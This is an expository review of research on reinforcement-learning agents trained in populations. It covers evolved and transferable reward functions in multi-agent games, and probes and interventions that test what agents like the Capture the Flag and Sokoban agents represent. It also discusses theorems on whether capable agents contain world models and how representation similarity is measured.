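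In the 2019 version of the test scene, one player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited on the left or the right. Over 100 episodes per side, an early snapshot of the agent completed 0 passes on one side and 31 on the other, while a late snapshot completed 76 and 56. In the humanoid version, the trained agents kicked towards the teammate's wing 60% of the time. This is a modest improvement for a scene designed to favour passing.

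The 2019 agents trained with teammates drawn from the whole population, while each humanoid played with a copy of itself. A humanoid's sensitivity to its teammate may therefore partly reflect sensitivity to its own habits.

### Rewards that depend on how the others are doing

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, made each agent's reward depend partly on the other players. They trained 50 agents, five to a game, in two grid worlds where selfish play benefits an agent at first but later hurts everyone.

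In *Cleanup*, players earn a point for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a separate body of water, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. Cleaning earns nothing, and a player who goes off to clean leaves the apples to the others. Every episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow until somebody cleans.

In *Harvest*, apples grow back without any cleaning, but only where other apples remain nearby. Each player does best in the short run by picking quickly, but if all five do so, they strip the field for good. In both games, a player can also give up one point to tag another player, who then loses 50, so players can punish freeloaders.

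An agent's total reward is its own points plus an intrinsic reward *u*, which a very small neural network computes from five numbers, one for each player:

u(f) = vᵀ · max(0, Wᵀf + b).

In the version that worked best, each number in *f* is a running total of one player's points, with older points counting less. Each step multiplies the total by 0.975 and adds the player's new points, so an apple from 27 steps ago counts about half as much as a new one. The network has two hidden units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the five totals, adds a constant from *b*, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The two weights in *v* then turn these outputs into a reward or penalty.

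That makes 14 numbers for evolution to set, about as many as in the Capture the Flag table. But mutation here adds or subtracts 0.1 instead of multiplying, so a weight can pass through zero and change sign. Evolution could therefore determine whether an agent is rewarded or penalized for another player's success.

Wang and colleagues formed groups of five in two ways. Random matching draws any five agents. Assortative matching ranks agents by how cooperative they have recently been and groups those of similar rank. The table gives the results for the reward network that uses past points.

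| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total reward near 0 | Total reward near 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One for each agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One for each agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five players | Random | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

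Individual networks fail under random matching because selection compares agents by their own points. Suppose a mutation rewards an agent when other players collect apples, so it learns to clean the water. All five players benefit, but the agent that cleans collects fewer apples than the four that stay in the field, so the helpful reward tends to disappear. Assortative matching protects it because cleaners then play mostly with other cleaners. But the researchers had to write the measure of cooperativeness themselves, and most games provide no such reliable signal.

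Another solution is to evolve a separate population of shared reward networks alongside the population of policies. In each episode, all five players use the same reward network but have different policies. Selection still depends on a player's own points for policies, but it depends on the group's total for reward networks. A network that leads everyone to clean therefore beats one that leads everyone to wait. Shared reward networks did as well as inequity aversion, a hand-designed rule from earlier work that lowers an agent's internal reward when players' rewards are unequal.

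This comparison changes several things at once, because the shared networks give all five players the same motive, are selected by group score, and are paired with many different policies. Wang and colleagues do not report a version with individual networks selected by group score, so the results do not show which change had the largest effect. The concern for the group also came partly from the researchers, who chose the group's total as the measure of a good reward.

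In *Cleanup*, one of the two evolved weights in *v* ended close to zero, leaving a single active unit. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple social reward, in which other players' gains count as good. In *Harvest*, both weights grew large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this game needed a more complex reward because players also have to avoid taking too many apples.

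A made-up example shows how two opposite weights could do this. If one unit adds a point of reward for every point in the group's recent total, and the other subtracts two for every point above 10, the intrinsic reward rises until the total reaches 10 and falls back to zero at 20, so the group does best at a moderate pace. Wang and colleagues report the weights but not the resulting curve, so the real *Harvest* reward may work differently.

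The weights in *W*, which combine the five players' records, were all positive but otherwise arbitrary. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random matching, which gives an agent no reason to treat any particular co-player differently. That explains the weights for the four co-players' records better than the weights for the agent's own record, which is always the first input.

They also tested a version that replaced past points with each player's own estimate of its future points. It did worse and was less stable, probably because those estimates are poor until the players have learned a good deal. Both versions assume that every agent can see exactly how well the others are doing, which isn't possible in most games.

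The shared reward networks come closer to a reward that works for other learners. Each network had to work with whichever five policies the program drew, so it could not depend on the habits of one learner. But those policies came from the population it evolved with, and they had already learned skills under other reward networks. A stricter test gives the reward to an untrained agent.

### Giving a learned reward to a new agent

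Zheng and colleagues ran that test in small grid worlds with a single player. In the world they call *Random ABC*, an agent can walk to one of three objects. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5, then keeps all three fixed. A sensible learner avoids B, tries A and C once each, and then keeps going to the better one.

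The learned reward led new agents to do almost exactly this. It is a recurrent network that receives the whole history of the agent's lifetime, so the reward for the same visit can change over time. If the agent had tried A but not C, the network gave more reward for C, and once the agent had tried both, it gave more for the better one. In another world, where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the network began to penalise the agent's usual choice a few episodes before the swap. The agent's behaviour became more varied, and the agent adapted faster when the values swapped.

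The learned reward performed much worse without the lifetime history, so part of its usefulness comes from a record of what the particular learner has already tried. The Capture the Flag table has no such record, since a captured flag earns an agent the same amount in its first match as in its last.

Zheng and colleagues then tested the reward on three kinds of agents that it had not been used to train. For the first, they swapped the left and right actions, and the up and down actions. For the second, they added four diagonal moves. For the third, they changed the learning algorithm. They had developed the reward with actor-critic learners, which train a policy and a value function together, but these new agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly. The reward helped all three kinds.

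For comparison, the researchers transferred policies with two established methods, RL² and MAML. RL² trains a recurrent policy that adapts through its memory over a whole lifetime, and MAML finds a starting policy that a few learning updates can fit to a new task. Both did poorly when the actions changed meaning. Neither could be used with extra actions or a different learning algorithm, because a trained policy has no outputs for the new actions and is tied to its own learning algorithm.

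When nothing changed, RL² did better than the learned reward. An agent with a transferred policy can already find its way around the grid, while an agent with only a transferred reward starts by moving at random. RL² and MAML, which both transfer policies, did well from the first episodes, but the agents with the learned reward later overtook MAML and came close to RL².

Zheng and colleagues explain the difference as one between knowing "what to do" and knowing "how to do it". If left and right are swapped, "get to object A" is still good guidance, but "press left" is not. In their environments, the reward depends on changes in the agent's situation, not on the button that caused them, so a new agent can learn which buttons to press.

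Zheng and colleagues show that a reward fitted to one learner can suit another, which Singh and colleagues' work had given reason to doubt. But the new agents were tested in the same kind of grid, with object values from the same ranges, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well a reward would work in a different game. There were also no other players to adapt to.

A learned reward affects an agent's behavior only through training updates, which change its policy over many episodes. An agent that meets unfamiliar players for a single match has to rely on the policy it already has. However well its reward might transfer, one match is too short for the reward to improve that policy usefully.

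The exception, as with the FTW agent, is a network that takes the latest reward as an input. Wang and colleagues' agents have such networks, so in *Cleanup* a player could tell from the intrinsic reward that others far outside its view are collecting apples.

A search can also work on the update rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. Zheng and colleagues count their own method as part of this wider research because a reward affects an agent only through its updates. They argue that some learned rules are less portable than learned rewards, and that one such method, ML³, cannot carry over to an agent with different inputs or actions. Anyone transferring an update rule therefore has to check what it takes as input, just as with a reward.

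### Rewards that language models write

More recent searches produce rewards as formulas or computer programs, which people can read. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) train two language models together. One learns to carry out tasks in text-based worlds, such as household chores in the ALFWorld benchmark. The other, which is smaller, writes the reward that the first one learns from. Its own training signal is how well the first model does on separate validation tasks.

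The reward is a formula that combines four scores. One records whether the task succeeded, and the others give the average quality of the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. An example is

g₁ + (g₂ · g₃/2) − g₄/3.

A successful attempt (g₁ = 1) with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 in the three thirds earns 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25.

After the search, Cheng and colleagues train a fresh policy on the reward they found, a step the Capture the Flag study did not include. In the hardest ALFWorld test, agents train on four types of chore and are then tested on two others. A policy trained on the found reward succeeded in 65.0% of attempts, compared with 56.3% for one trained with the best hand-designed step rewards and 29.7% for one rewarded only for success.

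The reward transferred to another learner of the same kind, but this result doesn't show that the reward transfers to new tasks. The fresh policy started from the same language model as the policies in the search and learned from the same four types of chore. Once trained, that policy transferred to the new chores.

A second version of the method keeps a different reward for each stage of training and gives these rewards to the fresh policy in their original order. It raised success from 65.0% to 76.4% on the two new types of chore. In ScienceWorld, a text world of school science tasks, it raised success from 47.7% to 98.2% on familiar tasks but only from 30.1% to 31.3% on new ones.

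The rewards in Capture the Flag and football also changed during training. The final football weights put little emphasis on running at the ball, which a beginner has to learn. A new agent may therefore need the whole sequence of rewards, not only the last one. But each reward has to arrive when the learner is ready for it, so a faster or slower learner would need different timing.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether their search could recover from a designer's mistake. For a set of mathematics problems, they reversed the formatting score so that good formatting counted as bad. The reward writer learned to give that score a negative weight, so that good formatting was rewarded again. The Capture the Flag search could not have corrected a reversed score in this way.

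Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, go further by using no fixed task. Each member of their population is a reward program paired with the policy trained on it. One language model takes the population as input and selects what kind of behaviour to try next, and another writes the code. The method then scores every policy under every reward. It keeps a pair only if the pair's policy scores higher on its reward than every other policy and random play.

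This selection rule favours rewards for behaviour that an agent can learn in the available training time and that the other policies perform less well. In a simulation of a running animal, the resulting rewards produced a backward gallop, a low crawl and repeated jumps on the spot. In a card world, the rewards were for ascending sequences, then for equal gaps between cards, and later for patterns involving prime numbers.

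Scoring every policy under every reward also shows that good performance under a reward is weak evidence that an agent trained on it. In one run, a policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* outscored several other policies on the rewards they had trained on. Those specialists died out, and the population's range narrowed until new rewards widened it again.

To test whether evolved policies could be reused, Bolouri and colleagues prepared ten card tasks before evolution began. They then froze 15 of the final policies and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 episodes of training, the controller won 61.7% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. Controllers using libraries from two simpler search methods won 53.3% and 46.7%. These episode counts exclude the computation needed to evolve the library,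 so evolving one makes sense only if people use it for many tasks.

*Habitats* reused the frozen policies in the ten tasks and trained no new agent on the evolved reward programs. It therefore shows that a varied set of rewards can produce useful skills, but leaves open whether the rewards themselves would help another learner.

### Would an evolved reward work among new co-players?

No study described so far reports training a new agent on an evolved reward among co-players from outside the population. Zheng and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues trained new learners on finished rewards, but their tasks have no co-players. Agents using Wang and colleagues' reward networks played with many co-players, all from one population. The football agents played outside teams, but those matches tested finished policies.

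An evolved reward can suit a new learner and still work badly with new co-players, so the second case needs its own experiment. Suppose a new agent learns *Cleanup* with the reward evolved in that game, while its four co-players are rewarded only for the apples they collect themselves. If the evolved reward works as Wang and colleagues believe, the agent earns intrinsic reward whenever the others eat apples. It might well learn to spend its time cleaning while they collect the apples.

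This could be a success by the measure that selected the reward, since the group's total would be higher than if nobody cleaned, but it would be a failure by the agent's own score. The two measures conflicted less in the original population because all five players had the same reward and were likely to share the cleaning.

Competitive games have a similar problem, though altruism isn't involved. A new agent that learns with a conceding penalty that was tuned to cautious opponents may defend too little against stronger attackers. Unlike a fixed policy, it could still learn from those matches.

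## What do these agents know about the game, and how is that measured?

During a match, a trained agent relies on its policy and on what its network has recorded about the match so far, such as which flag is missing and where the bases are. Jaderberg and colleagues looked for such information in the FTW agent by training small classifiers to predict facts about the game from the network's activity, and they found a good deal of it. But their comparison does not show how much of it came from training in a population, and they did not alter the information to see whether the agent's choices depend on it.

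### How a linear probe works

The FTW agent's recurrent network carries a long list of numbers, *h*, from one step to the next. A linear probe tests whether this list contains a particular fact, such as whether the agent's teammate has the flag.

1. The researchers let a trained agent play many matches and save *h* at every step.
2. For each step, they look up the true answer in the game engine, which tracks everything on the map, including what the agent cannot see.
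3. They choose a weight for each number in *h*, and a constant *b*, so that the weighted sum tends to be high when the answer is yes and low when it is no. Logistic regression, the method used for the FTW agent, converts the sum into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
4. They check the probe's answers on matches that they did not use to choose the weights.

A linear probe is deliberately simple and can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. If one of those numbers represents "our flag is missing" and another represents "their flag is missing", no choice of weights lets the probe detect that exactly one flag is missing. So when a linear probe succeeds in detecting a fact, the network's activity must already represent that fact fairly explicitly.

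Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" They applied each to five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gives 200 features. If a frame here means one of the agent's own steps, every question concerns a moment within 1.3 seconds of the present.

The data covered 4.5 million game situations, the equivalent of 1,000 full matches. The researchers split the matches into three groups and tested each group with probes fitted on the other two. Keeping each match in one group matters because neighbouring steps are almost identical, and a probe tested on near-copies of its training examples would look better than it is.

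Each probe's score is its AUCROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how many true cases the probe catches as its threshold for answering yes falls and false alarms increase. The AUCROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random situation where the answer is yes than to a random one where it is no. For example, if a probe gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three situations where the answer is yes, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two where it is no, it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUCROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing scores 50%, so a score of 70% is only 20 percentage points better than chance.

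Even with a high AUCROC, most of a probe's yes answers can be wrong, because the score doesn't depend on how often the true answer is yes. For example, if a state occurs in 1% of situations, a probe with an AUCROC of 91% might answer yes in roughly 80% of those cases and in 15% of the others. At those rates, 10,000 situations would produce 80 correct yes answers and 1,485 wrong ones, so only about one yes in twenty would be right.

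The best achievable score may also be below 100%. An agent's observations don't fully determine where an unseen opponent is or what will happen in the next second, so some answers would be wrong even if the network used those observations perfectly.

### What the probes found in the FTW agent

Jaderberg and colleagues single out one comparison to show how well the FTW agent represents earlier events. It concerns the state in which both flags are stray, meaning dropped away from their bases. The AUCROC for this state was 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for an agent trained by self-play, so the probe misranked 9 in 100 random pairs for the FTW agent and 30 in 100 for the other. This state is one of 200 features, and the gap on a typical feature may be smaller.

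Jaderberg and colleagues also probed snapshots of the agent from different points in training. Information about the agent's own base appeared first, followed by the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later by tagging and the teammate's situation. They describe the early items as immediately useful, but these may also be easier to see. On indoor maps, the red team's base is coloured red and the blue team's base blue, so a single image can reveal which base the agent is in, while a teammate is often out of sight.

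Some facts about the game could be read from single neurons. The researchers recorded 100 matches (450,000 steps) against scripted bots of medium skill. For each fact, a program searched for the neuron and the activation threshold that best separated the steps where the fact was true from those where it was false. They called a neuron distinctly selective if this classification was right more than 97% of the time. The FTW agent had four such neurons and the self-play agent had two. One of the FTW neurons was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 matches of training, but a single neuron carried it by about 200,000 matches.

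The 97% threshold is less strict for facts that are rarely true. If something is true only 2% of the time, always answering no is right 98% of the time. This is unlikely to matter for flag possession, since players carry flags often.

The researchers also plotted the agents' network activity with t-SNE, which places similar activity patterns close together in two dimensions. The FTW agent's activity formed groups that matched flag status, room type, and whether the agent was waiting to return after being tagged. The self-play agent's groups were less distinct, especially for flag possession.

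Besides its recurrent state, the FTW agent has an external memory that the network writes to as it plays and can read from later. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded where the agent had been when it wrote the entries it later read, and compared this with reading entries from the match at random. Across 1,000 generated maps, the fully trained agent read entries written near its own base and just outside the opponents' base more often than chance. In one example match, it recalled its own recent path while first exploring, and later, from almost the same place, it recalled entering the opponents' base. This would help an agent find its way on an unfamiliar map, but nobody tested whether erasing those entries made its navigation worse.

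The 32 groups of play, which showed agents waiting in the opponents' base or following a teammate, come from a separate analysis that doesn't use the agents' network activity. It describes each step of a match by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent is in and whether it can see its teammate. A neural network compresses each two-second piece of play into 128 numbers, and a statistical model sorts the results into the groups. A player's behavioural profile is how often each group occurs in their play. Human profiles were closest to that of the FTW agent after 200,000 matches, around the time it overtook strong human players, and less like that of the finished agent.

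These profiles are evidence of the agents' habits, which may require little knowledge of the game. For example, an agent can follow a teammate just by keeping it in the middle of the screen.

### Did training in a population produce this knowledge?

The FTW agent, which scored 91%, and the self-play agent, which scored 70%, differ in much more than their co-players. Only the FTW agent had evolved rewards, automatically tuned learning settings, a temporal hierarchy and an external memory, and any of these could have improved its representation. Its probe also reads the state of both the fast and the slow part of the agent, so it may have scored higher simply because it had more inputs.

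DeepMind had already trained the simpler versions needed to separate these causes. In the flag-fetching test, training in a population raised the average from 9 flags to 14 among agents with default points, and adding the hierarchy raised it from 23 to 37 among agents with evolved rewards. But the reported probe scores cover only the self-play agent, the full FTW agent and an untrained FTW network, so it is unknown whether these changes also increased the agents' knowledge of the game.

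Jaderberg and colleagues write that the agents were never trained to represent these facts, which therefore emerged "purely through RL-based training". This is true in that no agent received the probe questions during training, but side tasks also shaped the network. One of them was to predict from three successive images whether a reward was about to follow. In the FTW agent, any of the thirteen events could produce that reward, including an opponent returning a flag, so this task directly encouraged the network to pick up visual signs of them. For agents with default points, only six events produced a reward to predict.

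Some of this information may have come from the reward, because the FTW network receives its previous reward as an input. That reward marks seven events that earn no points by default, including a teammate taking the opponents' flag, opponents taking the team's own flag, and a tag that makes the agent drop the flag it was carrying. Events like these lead up to both flags being stray, and a network can learn to tell them apart if they produce different amounts of reward. This is an inference from the agent's design, and the preprint does not test it.

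All the agents share the same overall architecture, but the written description lists the previous reward as an input only for the FTW agent's recurrent core, so it is unclear whether the self-play agent received it too. This makes little difference to the argument, because the self-play agent would still have seen zero for those seven events if it had the input, and the FTW agent's advantage would have been larger if the self-play agent lacked it.

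This explanation is weaker the more the agents could learn from the flag status shown on the screen. There is evidence that the FTW network uses this display. The researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected a neuron that tracks whether an opponent is holding a flag. The neuron was sensitive first to the opponent carrying the flag and then, after that opponent had been tagged and the flag returned, to the on-screen information. If both agents relied mainly on the display, the reward added little, and the difference in scores needs another explanation. Replacing the reward input with zeros, recording new matches and fitting the probes again would test this.

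### Information that an agent may not use

A network can carry information that has no effect on its choices. An untrained recurrent network, for example, mixes its inputs at random without erasing them, so a probe might well be able to tell from the result whether the walls are red or blue. It was therefore useful that Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained FTW network, because the difference between the trained and untrained scores measures what training added better than the trained score's distance from 50% does.

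Another check, the control task, tests whether the probe can memorise arbitrary answers. The researcher assigns answers at random, for example by tossing a coin once for each map, and trains a probe to reproduce them. If the probe succeeds, its accuracy on real questions is weaker evidence about the network. Large probes are more likely to memorise answers than linear ones.

Neither check shows that the agent uses the information. To test that, researchers need to intervene on the network by changing its activity without changing the game, then see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. In the FTW agent, they could activate the neuron for "my teammate has the flag" while the flag is still in the opponents' base. If the agent stopped going for the flag and began to defend or escort, its choices would depend on that neuron. If nothing changed, the neuron might be a by-product,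 or the network might also hold the same information elsewhere. The preprint reports no such experiment. In the football studies, Liu and colleagues moved a teammate's position, but this changed the agent's input, so it cannot show what the network represents between input and action.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most thorough test of this kind on a game-playing agent used Sokoban, a one-player puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The agent can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning planned ahead, even though it had no built-in component for predicting what its moves would do.

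The agent's network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The network updates these numbers three times before each move. For each square, Bush and colleagues asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The true answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the episode ended.

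They first trained linear probes on only the network's 32 activity values for the square in question, and trained others on the picture of the board for comparison. The probes on the network's activity did far better, so the network had computed something that a linear probe could not get from the board. Adding the activity for the eight neighbouring squares improved the probes only slightly, which means that the information about each square is mostly in that square's own values.

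The probes' answers for all the squares form a map of the agent's intended moves, and the researchers could watch it develop. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some cases, the agent replaced a blocked short route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its network had 15 extra updates, and the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those updates.

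For the interventions, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe for "never" has a weight for each of the 32 numbers, and adding these weights to the activity at a square makes the network represent that square as one the agent will not use. The researchers added these weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size. The table shows how often each kind of intervention succeeded in 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box.

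| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A comparison with random vectors is necessary because disturbing the network is sometimes enough to change the route. In most cases, random vectors sent the agent or box the long way about 30% of the time, though this varied widely from one vector to another. The probe weights worked much more often, and in the examples the researchers show, the plan decoded with the probes changed along with the route.

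Bush and colleagues also checked when these representations appeared in training. In snapshots from the first 50 million steps, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the intervention results.

This kind of study is easier in Sokoban than in Capture the Flag. The agent sees the whole board, nothing moves unless the agent does, and the network's layout matches the grid, so the researchers knew where in the network to look for information about each square. Sokoban has no other players, and the agent wasn't trained in a population. The study therefore shows that an agent trained only on rewards can form plans and act on them, but it doesn't test whether training with many co-players helps. If an FTW agent forms plans, they would also have to account for three other players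 whose moves it doesn't control.

### Models trained on records of games

Much of the research on representations of games uses language models trained to predict the next item in a written record of moves, rather than networks trained to win. The best-known example is a model trained on sequences of legal Othello moves. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Kenneth Li and colleagues could reconstruct the board from this model's activity using nonlinear probes, although the model had only received lists of moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later did the same with linear probes. Adam Karvonen extended the work to chess and found that a model's activity also carried an estimate of the players' skill.

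In Othello and chess, the moves so far determine the position completely. Poker is closer to Capture the Flag because players must act without seeing everything. Kamel and colleagues trained a model based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. They then probed the model for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, which follows from the visible cards. They also probed for the hand's equity, its estimated chance of winning, which depends partly on cards the player can't see.

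A linear probe identified hand rank correctly about 80% of the time, and a small neural network probe about 98%. The network probe's score is harder to interpret because it may have computed part of the rank itself. The rank follows from cards in the record, and the information was strongest in the earliest layers. Training a probe directly on the cards, as Bush and colleagues did with the board, would help show whether the network probe did this.

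The probe's predictions of equity had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, so they account for about 35% of the variation. The model apparently represents something about the strength of a hand, but far less than a full estimate of the odds. The main experiments include no interventions, so they don't show whether the model uses this information to predict play. The model's training hands came from simple simulated players and included too few straights and flushes to probe for them.

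The theory behind the poker study is still useful for Capture the Flag. When part of the game is hidden, the best a player can do is keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden situation. In poker, these situations are the cards other players might hold, and in Capture the Flag they would include where unseen opponents might be. The FTW questions are yes-or-no questions about facts, and a probe can answer them fairly well even if the network stores only a best guess. A test for a belief state would compare the probe's probabilities with the correct probabilities given what the agent has seen.

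### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

All this evidence comes from particular networks. A more general argument is that any sufficiently capable agent must have a model of its world. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, from 2026, traces this argument to a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the good regulator theorem proves much less than its slogan suggests. It shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that gives the same response to every state would meet that condition.

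Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about world models in the strict sense, which predict the effects of actions, including those the agent would never choose. The FTW probes do not test for such a model, because the answer to a question like "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" depends on what happens when the agent behaves as it usually does.

The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

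- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules do not change over time, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent sees the full state.
- The agent receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions accordingly, without randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as "reach this state, then on the next step reach that one", or a choice between several such sequences. The number *n* is the goal's depth.
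- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

Let P be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that one can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

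If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, P can be estimated to within about 0.105 from an agent that can handle goals of depth 51. At depth 5,001, the error is at most about 0.011. A more capable agent must therefore contain a more accurate model, though that model may still contain little information about rare events.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a certain shot hits 30% of the time. The agent's goal is either to step left first and then hit at most *k* of ten such shots, or to step right first and then hit more than *k*. A competent agent steps right when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, because more than *k* hits is then the more likely outcome, and steps left when *k* is 3 or higher. The point where it switches shows that the hit rate is around 30%. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model. The method needs no access to the network's activity and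 no labelled examples, so it avoids the doubt about whether the knowledge was already in the network or came from training the probe.

The agent must plan over several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. But the condition on failure may be stricter than necessary. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, and the method still recovered the model with a low average error.

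Later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that act randomly and see only part of the state, provided that their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing about its world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) requires competence only on average over a range of tasks, and derives a partial world model from this weaker assumption.

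The extension to hidden states is weaker than it appears. Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Since there is no deadline, the best policy for these goals is to choose one bet and then move at random. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

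The FTW agent does not meet the theorem's main condition, because it takes no goal as an input. It has one fixed policy, so it cannot be given a choice between two bets about its shots. A match also breaks the condition that every state can be reached from every other, since the clock only runs down and captures are never undone. These are inferences from the agent's design, as Richens and colleagues do not discuss it. The theorem therefore does not establish whether the FTW agent contains a world model. The Sokoban agent comes slightly closer to meeting the conditions, because the targets on the board tell it where the boxes have to go, but it too has only one kind of goal, and its pushes can be irreversible.

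Richens and Everitt published a related theorem in 2024 that may be more relevant to population training, because it concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. It shows that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The theorem requires near-optimal play across a wide family of changes to how the environment works. FTW agents get a new map and different co-players in each match, but the rules, the controls and the effects of a tag in Capture the Flag always stay the same. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, the agent observes only its own history, as the FTW agent does, so any model of the world has to be in its memory. The natural way to test for such a model in the FTW agent is therefore to intervene on its recurrent state and external memory.

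## Do agents trained together share representations, and do they represent one another?

The probe results for Capture the Flag show what information about a match an FTW agent's network encoded, but not whether the thirty agents in the population represented the game in the same way, or whether an agent represented what its co-players were trying to do. Training together gives some reason to expect both, but most of the evidence on either question comes from agents that trained alone or by other methods.

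### Three kinds of sharing

A shared representation can mean three things. Within one agent, several outputs can use the same internal activity, as the FTW agent's policy, value estimate and side tasks do. Two agents can develop similar representations, even if each has its own weights. And one network can play many policies, with something extra to select which one.

A representation shared within an agent may not suit every output equally well. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks of nearly identical design to navigate a simulated maze. One learned with DQN, which estimates the value of each action. The other learned with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and learns a value estimate from the same layers. Both solved the maze, but PPO's value estimates were less accurate, and its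 shared layers mostly grouped places by which way to turn.

### Likeness through descent

Population-based training makes it hard to interpret similarities between agents' representations. FTW agents copy one another's networks, so closely related agents could represent the game in similar ways even if it allows many equally good representations.

Networks can also develop similar representations without copying. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020) reports that this happened in Q-learning ensembles, where several networks estimate the same action values, even though each network learned from separate samples of a shared store of experience. FTW agents do not learn from a shared store, but they play in the same matches and so see many of the same events.

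Comparing agents from different populations would help to separate these causes. These agents have no common ancestors, so any likeness between them must come from the game, the network design or the learning method. Studying a population whose agents train together but never copy one another would show how much likeness comes from having the same co-players.

### Measuring similarity

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron does not work well, because the same information can sit in different neurons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and record the activity in two tables, *X* and *Y*, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, they compute

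CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose four agents face the same four situations, one for each combination of whether a teammate has the flag and whether the agent is in its own base. Let F be 1 when the teammate has the flag and −1 otherwise, and let B be 1 when the agent is in its base and −1 otherwise.

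| Agent | Activity of its neurons | CKA with agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F, B | 1 |
| 2 | F + B, F − B | 1 |
| 3 | F | 0.71 |
| 4 | B | 0.71 |

Agent 2 scores 1 because it holds the same information as agent 1 in a different arrangement. Agents 3 and 4 have no information in common, and their CKA with each other is 0.

CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most. If agent 1's flag neuron varied between 3 and −3, agent 1's CKA with agent 3 would be 0.99, although agent 3 has no information about the base. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) demonstrates this weakness of CKA using language models. The researchers had to delete almost all the components of a layer's activity before CKA showed a bigger difference than it did between two training runs. Two game agents could therefore have a high CKA even if only one of them represents a small but important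 fact about a teammate.

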